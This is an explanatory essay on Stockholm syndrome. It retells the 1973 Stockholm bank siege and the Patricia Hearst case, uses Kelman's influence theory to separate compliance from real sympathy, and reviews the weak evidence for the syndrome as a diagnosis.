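# Stockholm syndrome and sympathy for a dominating captor

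## The Stockholm bank siege of 1973 and the naming of the syndrome

Stockholm syndrome is the popular name for a condition in which captives come to like, defend or side with their captors, and often turn against the people trying to free them. The name comes from a bank siege in Stockholm in August 1973, when an escaped convict held four employees for more than five days. At the end they embraced him, shook his hand and worried that the police would shoot him. The condition has never been an accepted psychiatric diagnosis. Some former captives and researchers reject the idea outright and see the behavior as simply a sensible way for frightened people to keep a dangerous man calm.

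Writers have since extended the term to abused partners, prisoners of war, kidnapped children and whole populations under a dictatorship. All these uses raise the question of whether people only obey a power they cannot escape or can also come to feel sincere good will toward it. The question applies to a man with a submachine gun and would apply equally to an AI system that people could no longer refuse or switch off.

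Most of what people repeat about the siege comes from a few investigators. The reporter Daniel Lang interviewed the hostages and the gunman for *The New Yorker* in 1974, and later accounts quote him constantly. The historian David King spent more than three years on a book about the case. In *A 1973 Bank Robbery Gave the World 'Stockholm Syndrome'*, King (2020) says he read the police files and court documents, spoke to hostages and both criminals, and used recordings from microphones the police had placed near the vault. Beaulieu's *Fifty years on, the bizarre bank heist that spawned 'Stockholm syndrome'* gives a day-by-day account based on Lang and King, which the chronology below mostly follows.

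### Six days at Norrmalmstorg

Jan-Erik Olsson, a 32-year-old safe-cracker serving three years for grand larceny, left prison on furlough in early August 1973 and did not return. On the morning of Thursday 23 August he walked into Sveriges Kreditbanken, a bank on Norrmalmstorg square, wearing a woman's wig, tinted sunglasses and rouge. He fired a submachine gun into the ceiling and announced in American-accented English that the party had begun. *Law Enforcement Policy and Ego Defenses of the Hostage*, a 1979 article by the FBI agent Strentz that draws partly on interviews with Stockholm police officers, gives the time as 10:15 and the number of people in the bank as about 60.

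Olsson shot one policeman in the hand and took three employees hostage: Kristin Enmark, 23, a stenographer in the loan department; Elisabeth Oldgren, 21, a cashier; and Birgitta Lundblad, 31, the only one with a husband and children. He tied their hands and feet. He wanted three million kronor, weapons, bulletproof vests, and a fast car. He also wanted Clark Olofsson to join him, a famous bank robber and prison escaper he knew from an earlier time in prison.

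The authorities gave him Olofsson. A Swedish magazine article on Zinio Unlimited says police fetched Olofsson from the prison in Norrköping after a government decision, then let him into the bank against the orders of the justice minister, Lennart Geijer, and the prime minister, Olof Palme. The psychiatrist Nils Bejerot had advised the police to agree. *'The one thing we're all afraid of is going insane'* (2024), a BBC article on hostage negotiation, adds that Olofsson was to work as an inside man in return for a shorter sentence. The second "captor" was therefore at least partly working for the authorities when he arrived, which makes the hostages' later warmth towards him seem less odd. Olofsson recalled that the hostages were terrified when he arrived and calm within five minutes. He untied the women. While looking round the building, he found a fourth employee, Sven Säfström, 24, hiding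 in a stock room, and Säfström joined the hostages.

The police also delivered the money and a blue Ford Mustang, but kept the keys. Olsson rang Palme and threatened to kill the hostages. He put one of the women in a stranglehold, and she was screaming as he hung up. On the same day, Lundblad began to cry when she could not reach her family by telephone, and Olsson touched her cheek and told her to try again.

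Nobody outside the bank knew that the man in the wig was Olsson. The police decided he was Kaj Hansson, another escaped prisoner whom Olofsson knew, and brought in Hansson's teenage brother Dan to reason with him. Olsson responded by shooting. When the police then had Dan phone the vault, he hung up, called the officers idiots and told them they had the wrong man.

By Friday the hostages were on first-name terms with the two men. Oldgren felt claustrophobic in the vault, so Olsson tied a rope round her neck and let her walk about the bank on a thirty-foot leash. A year later she told Lang that she remembered thinking this was very kind of him. Olsson also put his jacket round the shoulders of a shivering hostage, either Oldgren or Enmark, depending on the account. History.com's *Stockholm Syndrome* relates that when the police commissioner came in to check on the captives' health, he found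 them hostile to him and relaxed with the gunmen. He told the press that he doubted the robbers would hurt people they got on with so well.

Frustrated by the stalemate, Olsson asked Säfström to let himself be shot in the thigh in front of the police, to prove that the threats were serious. Olsson promised that the bullet would only graze him. Säfström agreed, and Enmark encouraged him, saying it was only the leg. Säfström waited for a signal to get into position, but it never came. He told Lang that he still remembered how kind he had thought Olsson was for choosing the leg.

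At around five that afternoon, Enmark spoke to Palme by telephone, and radio and television stations broadcast parts of the call. She asked him to let the robbers drive off with the money and offered to go along as their captive. "I fully trust Clark and the robber," she said, in the English version that most accounts use. She said they had been very nice and that she was afraid the police would attack and get everyone killed. Dawn (2025) gives a different version of the call, in which Enmark also said the group had been telling stories and playing checkers. Palme refused, saying he could not let armed men and innocent people out on the roads together. Enmark told reporters much the same thing: "We are more afraid of the policemen than these two boys." Smithsonian Magazine's *The Six-Day Hostage Standoff That Gave Rise to 'Stockholm Syndrome'* reprints the New York Times report that quoted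 her.

These calls are the best evidence of what a hostage expressed during the siege, since they do not depend on anyone's memory. But the woman speaking was under an armed man's control, and she was asking for something he also wanted.

The Swedish public heard nearly all of it. A general election was less than a month away and the old king was dying when the siege took place. Both of the country's television channels covered it live, and according to King, 73 per cent of the viewing public was watching at the peak.

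Enmark and Lundblad had at least one chance to get away. Olsson let them go to the toilet unaccompanied, and both saw policemen hiding in the building, but neither ran. The New World's *The bank robbery that created Stockholm Syndrome, 50 years on* (2023) reports Lundblad's explanation that she "was part of a group" and that there did not seem to be anything she could do about it.

On Saturday morning an officer crept in and shut the vault door, with the hostages and both men behind it. Their food had come through that door, and closing it ended any hope Olsson still had of driving away. The police also cut the telephone to everyone but themselves. The six people were now shut in a carpeted room, which Strentz gives as 11 feet by 47, and didn't know when they would next eat. Olsson cut three leftover pears in half and shared them out, and the others noticed that he kept the smallest piece.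 Säfström said afterwards that when Olsson treated them well, they could think of him as "an emergency God". Enmark lay awake that night listening to the others and tried to breathe in time with them. She later said that the vault was their world and whoever threatened it was the enemy.

On Sunday a crew began drilling down through the steel and concrete of the ceiling. The police told Olsson that the hole was for him to hand over his gun, but the people below worked out that it was for gas. According to *Police Drill Hole Into Bank Vault*, a wire report printed in The Salt Lake Tribune on Monday 27 August, the drill broke through early that morning and the police chief, Kurt Lindroth, shouted down a demand for surrender, which Olsson refused. Olsson shot into the hole twice during these days and wounded a second policeman.

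He then stood the hostages beneath the opening with nooses round their necks, the ropes fixed to the top of a row of safe-deposit boxes. He told the police that the hostages would hang if gas knocked them out. He had told the hostages that fifteen minutes of tear gas would leave them with permanent brain damage. They believed him about the gas, or at least feared he might be right, but Enmark said in 2016 that she had not thought he would hang them. When they tired, Olsson let them stand in shifts, and Säfström asked whether he could stand in place of all four.

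By Tuesday 28 August the crew had drilled seven holes. The gas came in that evening, and the hostages were on their hands and knees, choking, before Olsson could get them back into the nooses. The two men shouted that they gave up. Strentz puts the end at nine o'clock, 131 hours after the first shots. (Smithsonian Magazine and The New World both date it a day late.)

The police ordered the hostages out first, but they refused. "No, Jan and Clark go first," Enmark shouted, because she expected the police to gun the men down once they were alone. At the vault door, Enmark and Oldgren hugged and kissed Olsson, Säfström shook his hand, and Lundblad asked him to write to her. Two of the women called to the police not to hurt the men. From her stretcher, Enmark called to the handcuffed Olofsson that she would see him again.

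### What the hostages did afterwards

The day after her release, Oldgren asked a psychiatrist whether there was something wrong with her. "Why don't I hate them?" she said. This may be the most revealing thing any of the four said, because she no longer had a gunman to placate and plainly found her lack of hatred as strange as everyone else did. Her lack of hatred does not show that she felt safe. Strentz reports that for weeks some of the hostages, while under psychiatric care, had nightmares in which the jailed robbers escaped, even though the same people said that they felt no hatred and that the two men had given them their lives back.

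The police investigated whether Enmark had planned the robbery with Olofsson, which is unlikely to have made her willing to testify. Sources differ slightly on who refused to testify. Dawn reports that the hostages refused as a group, while Salon's *Is Stockholm syndrome real* (2017) reports that Enmark refused. The court convicted both Olsson and Olofsson, and sentenced Olsson to ten years. An appeal court overturned Olofsson's conviction after he argued that he was only trying to keep the hostages safe.

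The encyclopedia entry *Stockholm syndrome* also says that the hostages raised money for the robbers' defence, but there is reason to doubt this. Strentz, writing less than six years after the siege, lists what the Stockholm hostages did later, and he includes prison visits but no fund. He attributes defence funds to American victims, among them passengers from a TWA flight hijacked in 1976. Later accounts may have confused the two cases.

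A more durable story is that one or two of the hostages became engaged to their captors. Strentz, an early source for it, states that one former hostage was engaged to Olofsson, citing only a November 1976 item in the newspaper supplement *Parade*. Olsson did become engaged, but not to a hostage. Women who had followed the case sent him admiring letters in prison, and he married one of them after his release in 1980. Enmark and Olofsson did meet again, and their families became friends. Salon reports that years after the robbery she had a relationship with one of the robbers. That is unusual, but it is different from a hostage leaving the vault in love, and it involved only one of the four hostages. Olofsson died in June 2025, aged 78, according to CTV News' *Stockholm Syndrome bank robber Clark Olofsson dies*.

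### Nils Bejerot and the name

Bejerot had been a consulting psychiatrist to the Stockholm police since 1958 and a physician at the city's remand prison since 1965. He researched drug dependence. During the siege he advised the police on tactics, starting with the decision to send Olofsson in. Once the vault door was shut, the police hoped that the people inside would form what Bejerot called a "bond of friendship", because a robber who had grown fond of his hostages would be less likely to shoot them. Something like this seems to have happened. Olsson later blamed the hostages for making it hard to kill.

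After the release, Bejerot explained the hostages' behavior to the public. King writes that he outlined the concept to the press. According to the encyclopedia entry, he attributed the behavior to brainwashing in a news broadcast. He called the condition *Norrmalmstorgssyndromet*, the Norrmalmstorg syndrome, after the square. On Saturday he had wanted the attachment to protect the hostages, but he now treated it as a sign that something had gone wrong in their minds.

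Bejerot was poorly placed to judge the hostages' minds. According to The New World, Enmark had criticised him to radio reporters from inside the vault, and he had refused to speak to her while she was a captive. She and Oldgren refused to meet him after their release, and he never tried to talk to Säfström. If this account is right, he described the inner state of four people without having examined at least three of them. His diagnosis also explained away their distrust of a police operation that he had helped to plan. None of this shows that he was mistaken. He had watched the siege at close quarters, and the behaviour he was trying to explain did occur. But the name began as a police adviser's remark to journalists, with no clinical study behind it. Enmark, who later became a psychotherapist, has called it a way of blaming the victim.

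Most people abroad did not know Norrmalmstorg, a square in Stockholm, and "Norrmalmstorg syndrome" became "Stockholm syndrome". King credits psychiatrists, psychologists and hostage negotiators with developing the idea, particularly at the New York Police Department and the FBI. One was Frank Ochberg, an American psychiatrist on a national task force on terrorism, who debriefed former hostages and wrote a definition for the FBI. By April 1979, Strentz was explaining "the Stockholm Syndrome" in the FBI's own bulletin.

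In the United States, Strentz advised negotiators to encourage the bond, for example by asking the hostage-taker to check on a captive's health or by talking to him about the captive's family. He told them to accept that hostages who survived this way might be hostile witnesses. The wider public learned of the idea through Patricia Hearst, a newspaper heiress who took part in a radical group's bank robberies after it kidnapped her in 1974, although according to The New World nobody used the term at her trial.

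The popular meaning of the syndrome changed over time. King listened to hours of recorded conversation from the vault and concluded that the usual conception of the syndrome was not part of the original story.

### Five states that the name runs together

"Stockholm syndrome" can refer to quite different things going on in a captive. Säfström's consent to being shot in the thigh can be read in five ways, one for each of the following terms.

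- *Compliance* is doing what a powerful party demands because of what it can do to you, with no change in what you feel or believe. Säfström said yes because Olsson had the gun and might have shot him anyway, somewhere worse.
- *Appeasement* is showing warmth, agreement or submission, deliberately or automatically, in a way that calms a dangerous party. He said yes without protest, and this helped to steady a frustrated and short-tempered man, whether or not Säfström intended the effect.
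- *Sympathy* is sincere good feeling or concern for the captor, whether or not the captive accepts the captor's cause. He really did think Olsson kind and wished him well, and still thought that people should not rob banks.
- *Identification* is taking on the captor's viewpoint because of the relationship with the captor. After a day and a night together he saw the stalemate as Olsson saw it, with the police as the obstacle and a wounded hostage as a reasonable way of shifting them.
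- *Conversion* is accepting the captor's cause as right, so that the belief survives without the captor. He came to think that Olsson was justified in seizing the bank and its staff, and would have gone on thinking so with Olsson in prison and unable to do him either harm or kindness.

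## How to tell a captive's compliance from real sympathy

Säfström could have agreed to the shooting in any of the five states, so an observer can't tell from his answer alone which state he was in. The states differ in what should make the behaviour stop. Säfström should have changed his mind once Olsson was in handcuffs if he had agreed only because Olsson had a gun, but not if he had come to believe in the robbery. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman developed a theory of influence along these lines in the 1950s and published an experimental test of it in 1958.

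### Kelman's experiment

Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, found that stronger pressure can produce more agreement while changing opinions less. Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their own views, then wrote essays on the subject. Kelman pressed one group hard to support the speaker, with instructions and the promise of an attractive reward, and left another group much freer. The pressured group sided with the speaker more often in their essays, but questionnaires given before and after showed that the freer group had changed its opinions more.

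Kelman then looked at more extreme cases, including religious conversion and what people were calling brainwashing. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), he recalls that the people in these cases had changed their beliefs, not just their outward behavior. But the new beliefs still needed outside support and had not become part of their own values.

Kelman distinguished compliance, identification and internalization (conversion), and predicted when each would show in behaviour. Compliance lasts only while whoever controls the rewards and punishments can observe it. Identification lasts while the relationship is on the person's mind. Someone who has internalized an idea acts on it wherever the values behind it are relevant. Kelman had no separate category for appeasement or simple sympathy.

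In the 1958 experiment, black first-year college students each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Kelman varied how the speaker came across. One speaker had power over things the students needed, one was attractive as a person to be associated with, one was expert and trustworthy, and the fourth, for comparison, was low on all three counts. The students then filled in three attitude questionnaires. They answered the first when the speaker was prominent in their minds and could see their answers, the second when he was prominent but could not see their answers, and the third when he was neither prominent nor able to see them.

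The results matched the theory. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed the change in attitude only when he could see what they wrote. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it only when he was on their minds, whether or not he was watching. Those who had heard the credible speaker showed it even when he was neither watching nor on their minds.

Applying Kelman's model to captives takes some care. He gave each speaker one kind of power, but a captor can have all three, since he may control the food, be the only company and supply the only news. A captive could therefore comply with one demand and identify with the captor over another on the same afternoon. Kelman also designed the model around a single one-way message, and his students did not fear for their lives.

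### Four tests

An investigator can't give a hostage three questionnaires, but can apply the same reasoning by asking four questions. Does the conduct continue when nobody is watching? Does it continue after release? Does the captive act for the captor without being asked and to their own detriment? Does the captive accept the captor's cause, or only like the person? The answers should differ across the five states.

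| State | Unwatched | After release | Unasked, at a cost | Cause or person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Stops | Stops | No | Neither |
| Appeasement | Stops if deliberate; may continue if automatic | Fades as the danger does | Only if it seems likely to calm the captor | Neither |
| Sympathy | Continues | May continue | Sometimes, for the person's sake | Person |
| Identification | Continues while the relationship is on the captive's mind | Fades as the relationship does | Yes | The captor's view, held through the person |
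| Conversion | Continues | Continues | Yes, for the cause | Cause |

The first test depends on whether the captive believes that nobody is watching. Someone who thinks the captor is listening behind the door, or that another captive will inform on her, will keep up the act in an empty room. Secret recording only partly solves this problem. After Patricia Hearst's arrest in 1975, her jailers secretly taped her conversations with family and friends, and the trial judge, Oliver Carter, denied a defence motion to suppress the recording (*United States v. Hearst*, 1976). But a prisoner may suspect a microphone, and she may also be acting for the visitor. For whole populations, some survey methods let people answer without exposing themselves. A captor's absence can also be misleading. Enmark and Lundblad did not run when Olsson let them go to the toilet alone, but he was still holding their colleagues.

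After release, a captive is away from the captor and among police, relatives and reporters, who all have views about how a victim ought to feel. If she disowns the captor within weeks, she may have been pretending, or she may equally have identified with him and lost the feeling once he was out of her life, as Kelman's theory predicts. Lasting warmth is also ambiguous. It may come from fear that he will get out of prison, or from traumatic bonding, an attachment that abuse mixed with kindness is said to produce. Neither requires her to believe in his cause.

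The best evidence that a captive is doing more than complying is that they help the captor unasked and at some risk or loss to themselves. This test can mislead because frightened people learn to anticipate demands. The risk or loss also has to be judged as the captive saw it. When Enmark offered to drive off with the robbers, she seemed to be taking a great risk for them, but she thought a police assault would be more dangerous.

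A captor can write a speech supporting the cause and make the captive read it out. Another Kelman experiment, published in 1960, suggests what to look for instead. He gave some listeners reasons to connect a new science-teaching programme with a value they already held, and told others which groups were for and against it. The first listeners developed more flexible and complex attitudes, and applied them more readily to other issues. A converted captive should likewise be able to argue for the cause in her own way and extend it to matters the captor never raised, while someone who is reciting will stay close to the script. This test can go wrong if the captive held similar opinions before the kidnapping. She may also accept the cause but detest the person who taught it to her.

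### Patricia Hearst and the Symbionese Liberation Army

The Hearst case offers evidence on all four tests. Hearst was 19 and living in Berkeley, California, when three armed members of the Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA), a small revolutionary group, forced their way into her home on the evening of 4 February 1974. In *Patty's Got a Gun*, Graebner describes how they gagged and blindfolded her, hit her in the face with a rifle butt and shut her in the boot of a car.

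Much of the account of what followed comes from her own testimony. Famous Trials' *Closing Defense Argument of F. Lee Bailey* reprints part of her cross-examination by the prosecutor, James Browning, who read out an affidavit she had signed after her arrest. It described a closet five to six feet long and about three feet wide, where she lay bound and blindfolded and could not eat for about ten days. In mid-March the group moved her in a garbage can to a second closet, in San Francisco.

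A radio station received the first recording of Hearst's voice eight days after the kidnapping. She sounded frightened and asked her father to do what the SLA wanted. In a recording made public fifty-nine days after the kidnapping, she said that the group had given her a choice between release and joining, that she had chosen "to stay and fight", and that she was now called Tania, after a woman who had fought alongside Che Guevara in Bolivia. On 15 April security cameras filmed her with a carbine in a branch of the Hibernia Bank, where the group took $10,692 and shot two bystanders. On a tape released soon afterwards, she said the idea that she had been brainwashed was ridiculous.

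A month later Hearst was sitting alone in a van across the street from Mel's Sporting Goods in Inglewood, near Los Angeles. Two SLA members, William and Emily Harris, were inside. Staff caught William Harris trying to shoplift and held him on the ground. Hearst fired at the shop with two guns, and the Harrises got away. The next day, 17 May, six other members died when police attacked their hideout in Los Angeles and it burned down. The group's leader, an escaped convict named Donald DeFreeze, was among the dead. Hearst and the Harrises stayed in hiding until their arrest in San Francisco on 18 September 1975.

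### What the tests show in her case

The "Tania" recording is weak evidence of what Hearst felt. She testified that she read it from a script in the closet after DeFreeze told her he would have her killed if she refused. When Browning asked whether the group had really offered her the choice, she said, "Sort of, yes." But DeFreeze had told her earlier that the group was thinking of killing her or keeping her, so she did not believe him when he later said she could go home. The robbery is not much better evidence. According to her affidavit, the SLA ordered her to let the bank's camera photograph her and to say her name aloud. The SLA would have had less need to make sure she was incriminated if it had trusted her.

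The shooting at Mel's points the other way. Nobody was in the van to give her an order, and she put herself in considerable danger to free people she later said she feared. She explained that the SLA had held classes every day, including on what to do if this happened. "I didn't even think. I just did it," she said, and added that the Harrises would have killed her if she had done nothing and they had escaped. The two explanations do not fit together well, because someone who acts without thinking is not working out what the Harrises will do to her. But the first is plausible on its own. Drill is meant to make people act without deciding to, so a drilled captive can pass the third test without any feeling for her captors.

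She also missed many chances to leave. On the day of the shooting, she and the Harrises abducted a young man, Thomas Matthews, and took his van. LexPlug's case brief *United States v. Hearst* records his testimony that she could have escaped or signalled for help but did not. She later crossed the country by car with Jack Scott, a sympathiser, and his parents. None of them had a gun, and the Harrises were not there. She came back with only Scott, stopping at motels. When she was arrested, she and another woman were living some distance from the Harrises.

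Hearst's reasons for staying changed in strength. She said she could not walk away at Mel's because the rest of the SLA would come looking for her. That fear was reasonable then, but most of them were dead a day later. The police assault that killed them gave her a different reason to stay hidden. She told the court she had believed the FBI would kill her if the Harrises did not. William Harris had also hit her about four times, by her count, and once gave her a black eye.

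When Browning asked why she had not left Scott at a motel, she answered, "Where would I have gone?" She agreed that Scott would not have stopped her if she had had somewhere to go. Her answers suggest that something besides an immediate threat was holding her by then, since her wealthy family was looking for her and she did not regard going home as possible. They do not establish that she was loyal to the SLA.

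Hearst's conduct after her arrest is evidence against a sincere conversion. She kept up her allegiance to the SLA for some days, and reporters saw her raise her handcuffed wrists in a clenched-fist salute. By the trial, less than five months later, she said that all her statements in the group's favour, up to her arrival at the county jail, had been forced. A sincere revolutionary would probably have held out longer, although Hearst was facing prison and her parents were paying for her lawyers. Joel Fort, a physician who testified for the prosecution, asked in a note to journalists how hundreds of hours of questioning by lawyers and doctors before a trial affect a defendant's version of events. Famous Trials' *Direct Examination by Mr. Davis* reproduces the note.

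The evidence on Hearst's sympathy for her captors' cause and for the captors themselves is muddled. While in hiding, she and the Harrises worked on a book, part of which became known as the "Tania Interview". According to TIME's *The Law*, Browning told the jury that Hearst had written in it that she "began to feel sympathy" for the SLA's cause and eventually asked to join. Hearst testified that the Harrises gave her outlines and that what she wrote was false. But the manuscript contained true details of her life, such as a visit to Atlanta with her mother in 1973, and when Browning asked why she had volunteered them, she said she did not know. Because three people worked on the text, Kelman's distinction between someone's own reasoning and a recited line is difficult to apply. The defence wanted the psychologist Margaret Singer to testify as an expert on language, but the judge excluded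 her evidence.

When Hearst was arrested, she had a stone monkey face on a chain in her purse. William Wolfe, one of the SLA members who died in the fire, had given it to her. She testified that he had raped her and that she hated him, and that she kept the carving because she liked art. On a tape from June 1974 she had called him gentle and beautiful. One juror said afterwards that no woman would keep a love token from a man who had raped her. That assumption about how victims behave is a poor basis for deciding what Hearst felt. Even if the juror was right, the carving would show that she was attached to Wolfe, which is little evidence that she believed in the revolution.

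Compliance explains Patty Hearst's first ten weeks, up to the bank robbery, quite well, but it fits the next seventeen months less well, mainly because of the shooting at Mel's Sporting Goods and her travels with Jack Scott. Conversion doesn't easily explain how quickly she gave up the cause. Either identification with the only people she had left or habitual appeasement would explain more of the record, but the evidence doesn't clearly distinguish between them.

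### The trial and its aftermath

Jurors heard more than 200 hours of psychiatric testimony. The government had tried to exclude the defence experts, but Carter refused in another order. The psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West, testifying for the defence, drew on 23 hours of interviews. According to TIME's *TRIALS*, he considered the case a classic example of "coercive persuasion", in which Hearst had to win the SLA's acceptance or die. Robert Jay Lifton, whose work on thought reform had helped lead Kelman to the idea of identification, also testified for her. Fort, testifying for the prosecution, described an amoral and aimless young woman who was ready to adopt the first ideology she encountered. He also doubted that anyone could reconstruct her state of mind during a robbery that took place fifteen months before the defence psychiatrists first met her.

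Hearst's lawyer, F. Lee Bailey, used two defences that were hard to reconcile. According to an abstract published by the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, he claimed duress for the robbery and psychological coercion for the rest of her behaviour. Duress is a form of compliance, in which a person of sound judgement reasonably concludes that she must commit a crime or be killed. Psychological coercion assumes that the captors have damaged her judgement and caused a change deeper than compliance. The two claims are not strictly contradictory, because a captive can pass from one state to the other over nineteen months. But Hearst testified that she had been pretending out of fear throughout, which made the claim of psychological coercion harder to believe.

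The brainwashing argument also made some evidence useless as a test. TIME's *The Nation* reported that the prosecution would ask jurors to believe her taped denial that she had been brainwashed, while the defence would say that the brainwashing had produced the denial. On the defence's reading, it is hard to think of anything she could have said on the tape that would have counted against the theory.

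On Bailey's advice, Hearst refused 42 times to answer questions about her last year in hiding. TIME reports that Bailey himself admitted the refusals were devastating, especially alongside papers that bore her handwriting or fingerprints and suggested plans for other bank robberies. On 20 March 1976, after twelve hours of deliberation, the jury found her guilty of armed robbery and of using a firearm to commit a felony. One juror said that Bailey had made him accept or reject "the whole package", and that he could not reconcile the shooting at Mel's with the passive captive the defence had described.

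The court sentenced her to seven years. President Jimmy Carter commuted the sentence in February 1979, after she had served 22 months, and President Bill Clinton pardoned her on 20 January 2001. Neither the conviction nor the clemency establishes what she felt. The judge's instructions required an immediate fear for her life at the time of the robbery, so the jury could convict her without deciding whether she was a believer, and clemency does not depend on a finding about a prisoner's state of mind. Graebner thinks a jury would have acquitted her in 1965 and convicted her in 1985, because American attitudes to victims and personal responsibility changed in between. Nobody can test that, but the evidence left a lot of room for people to judge her by what they already believed.

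Popular accounts disagree about whether the defence ever used the term "Stockholm syndrome". Famous Trials writes that Bailey tried to prove that Hearst suffered from what people have variously called Stockholm syndrome or "POW Survivor Syndrome". EBSCO's *Kidnapped Heir Patty Hearst Helps Rob a Bank* also explains her behaviour through the syndrome, and reports a common view that Bailey made too little of one aspect of it, how captivity makes a hostage as helpless as a child. The New World's statement that nobody used the term at the trial is more convincing. According to TIME's report of his testimony, West spoke of coercive persuasion, and Graebner gives that phrase as the defence's own label. Strentz was still explaining the Stockholm syndrome to American police officers three years after the verdict. Later writers most likely applied the name to a defence that Bailey and his experts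 had argued as brainwashing.

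## Stockholm syndrome as a diagnosis and the evidence for it

Whether Patricia Hearst had Stockholm syndrome depends partly on what the term means, and the people who use it have never agreed on a definition. The definition that American police learned came from the psychiatrist Frank Ochberg. Strentz published it in 1979 and credited an interview with Ochberg the previous November. It has three parts: the captives have positive feelings towards their captor, they have negative feelings towards the police, and the captor often comes to return the captives' positive feelings.

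The definition also includes advice that police should encourage the bond, which helps explain why it differs so much from a psychiatric one. A diagnosis normally describes one person's condition, but the third part of this definition concerns the captor's feelings. Ochberg and Strentz were describing a siege that was going well for the negotiators.

Strentz had some evidence that captors do come to care. At Entebbe in 1976, a hijacker who had talked with the hostages fired at the attacking Israeli commandos rather than at the hostages. But in Huntsville, Texas, in 1974, a prisoner named Fred Carrasco took about 70 people hostage in the penitentiary library. He wrote affectionate letters to some he had released because they were ill, yet he still killed hostages on the last night of the siege. Strentz treated Carrasco as an exception. A few cases like these can't establish how often a captor's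 affection saves anyone.

Later police writers loosened the definition so that its three parts could occur separately. Under this definition, a hostage who detests her captor but thinks the police are incompetent shows an aspect of the syndrome.

W. Ronald Olin, an assistant police chief in Kansas, and the university professor David Born complained in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1983) that people were discussing the syndrome without a body of known facts. They preferred to define it by what hostages and captors do, as a positive rapport that arises when the two sides deal with each other in ways that benefit both and express more fear of the police than of each other. This definition has the advantage that an officer can observe the behavior, but a hostage who is only appeasing a gunman would meet it as easily as one who has grown fond of him.

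Experts also disagree about who can have the syndrome. Johnson (2021) notes in *Understanding Individuals with Stockholm Syndrome* that some experts require the captive and captor to have had no earlier relationship. That rule would exclude abused wives and most abused children, although other writers freely apply the term to them.

### Graham's four preconditions

The psychologist Dee Graham, who extended the idea to abusive relationships, listed the circumstances in which she expected a bond to form. Karan and Hansen (2018), in *Does the Stockholm Syndrome affect female sex workers?*, set out her four preconditions:

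- The captive perceives a threat to her survival and believes that the captor is willing to carry it out.
- She perceives some kindness from the captor amid the terror.
- She has no access to any perspective but the captor's.
- She believes that she cannot escape.

Graham's four conditions are possible causes of a bond, so finding them in a case doesn't show that the captive formed one. The list is useful as a prediction, which researchers could test by comparing captives who met all four conditions with captives who met only some.

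Karan and Hansen reviewed interviews with Indian sex workers that staff of the charity Apne Aap had collected between 2010 and 2012 for a newsletter to its supporters. They found all four preconditions in the women's accounts, called them the "main criteria" for Stockholm syndrome, and proposed that the syndrome contributes to the women's psychological difficulties. They also suggested a new name, "Sonagachi Syndrome", after a red-light district in Kolkata.

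The interviews are good evidence of terror and isolation but much weaker evidence of affection. Some women hoped to start a family with a trafficker or a client, which may have been real attachment. But to illustrate kindness, Karan and Hansen quote a woman describing how she realised that the man she loved had sold her. They also count food and shelter as kindness because these keep a woman alive, a standard that almost any captor with a living captive would meet. A woman might also not turn to the authorities for reasons other than affection. Karan and Hansen report that many women expected their families to reject them, and that some of the police were clients or abusers themselves.

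### What a diagnosis needs

In medicine, a syndrome is a group of signs and symptoms that tend to occur together, and doctors can name one before they know its cause. To establish Stockholm syndrome as a syndrome, researchers would at least have to show that liking a captor and resenting the police occur together more often than by chance. A definition that allows the parts to occur separately drops this requirement.

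Winiarski, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *Pop Psychology Diagnoses*, judge popular conditions by standards that the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze published in 1970. A valid diagnosis should distinguish the condition from similar ones, and the condition should run in families. The diagnosis should also predict how patients perform on laboratory and psychological tests, how their condition will develop and, ideally, how they will respond to treatment.

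These standards are meant to ensure that a diagnosis gives the clinician new information. A doctor who diagnoses schizophrenia learns something about the patient's likely family history and future. Winiarski and colleagues contrast this with an imaginary "baseball addiction syndrome", for people who watch every game, memorise the statistics and suffer when they miss the news. That diagnosis would only summarise what anyone could already see.

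Stockholm syndrome looks more like the baseball case. Writers also call it "traumatic bonding", so it isn't clearly distinct from similar conditions. Strentz acknowledged in 1979 that there was no evidence of how long it lasts. Winiarski and colleagues cite no research on whether it runs in families, which is an odd test for a reaction to being kidnapped, though people might inherit a susceptibility to it.

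The most serious attempt at a psychological test for Stockholm syndrome is a 49-item questionnaire that Graham and her colleagues published in 1995 after trying it on 764 undergraduate women. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that vary together, they found three groups. The first, "core Stockholm syndrome", consisted mainly of distorted ways of thinking that reduce the stress of abuse. The second reflected an inability to imagine life without the partner, and the third reflected diminished self-worth.

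This shows that some answers are correlated among students, but not that the students had a disorder or that a hostage who gave the same answers would have one. The second group of answers is particularly hard to interpret, because people in happy relationships may also be unable to imagine life without their partners.

The two main manuals that psychiatrists use, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, do not list Stockholm syndrome. Winiarski and colleagues attribute this to its unclear features, the shortage of systematic research and the lack of a reliable way to measure it. They call such conditions unvalidated rather than invalidated, because hardly anyone has done the studies that could have refuted them. Some captives may well grow fond of their captors even if no distinct disorder exists.

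### The 2008 review and the effect of publicity

Namnyak and colleagues reviewed the research in 2008, in *'Stockholm syndrome': Psychiatric Diagnosis or Urban Myth?* They searched four medical, psychological and nursing databases (PubMed, EMBASE, PsycINFO and CINAHL) and found only 12 papers that met their inclusion criteria. Most were case reports, and the writers used "Stockholm syndrome" in different ways. Nobody had described validated diagnostic criteria.

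The reviewers also compared five cases that English-language media had covered widely, looking for a recognisable pattern, and found four features in common. Their more important point was a warning that reporting and publication bias might explain the similarity.

The comparison of five famous cases included no captives who had failed to bond with their captors. A feature shared by all five tells us little if it is also present in most kidnappings, as a threat to the victim's life surely is. Journalists had also chosen the cases, and a hostage who defends her captor after release makes a much better story than one who hates him.

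An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 captives, or 5 per cent, bond with their captors, and that the press covers half of those 500 but only 1 per cent of the other 9,500. The news would then feature 250 captives who bonded and 95 who did not, so about 72 per cent of those covered would have bonded. A reader who followed every story would conclude that most captives bond with their captors, although only 5 per cent do.

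In this example, the true odds of bonding are 5 to 95. A bonded captive is 50 times as likely as any other to appear in the news, so the odds among publicised cases are 250 to 95. With the same bias in coverage, a true rate of 1 per cent would look like 34 per cent, and 20 per cent would look like 93 per cent. Nobody knows how strongly the press prefers one kind of story, so nobody can work out the true rate from the news.

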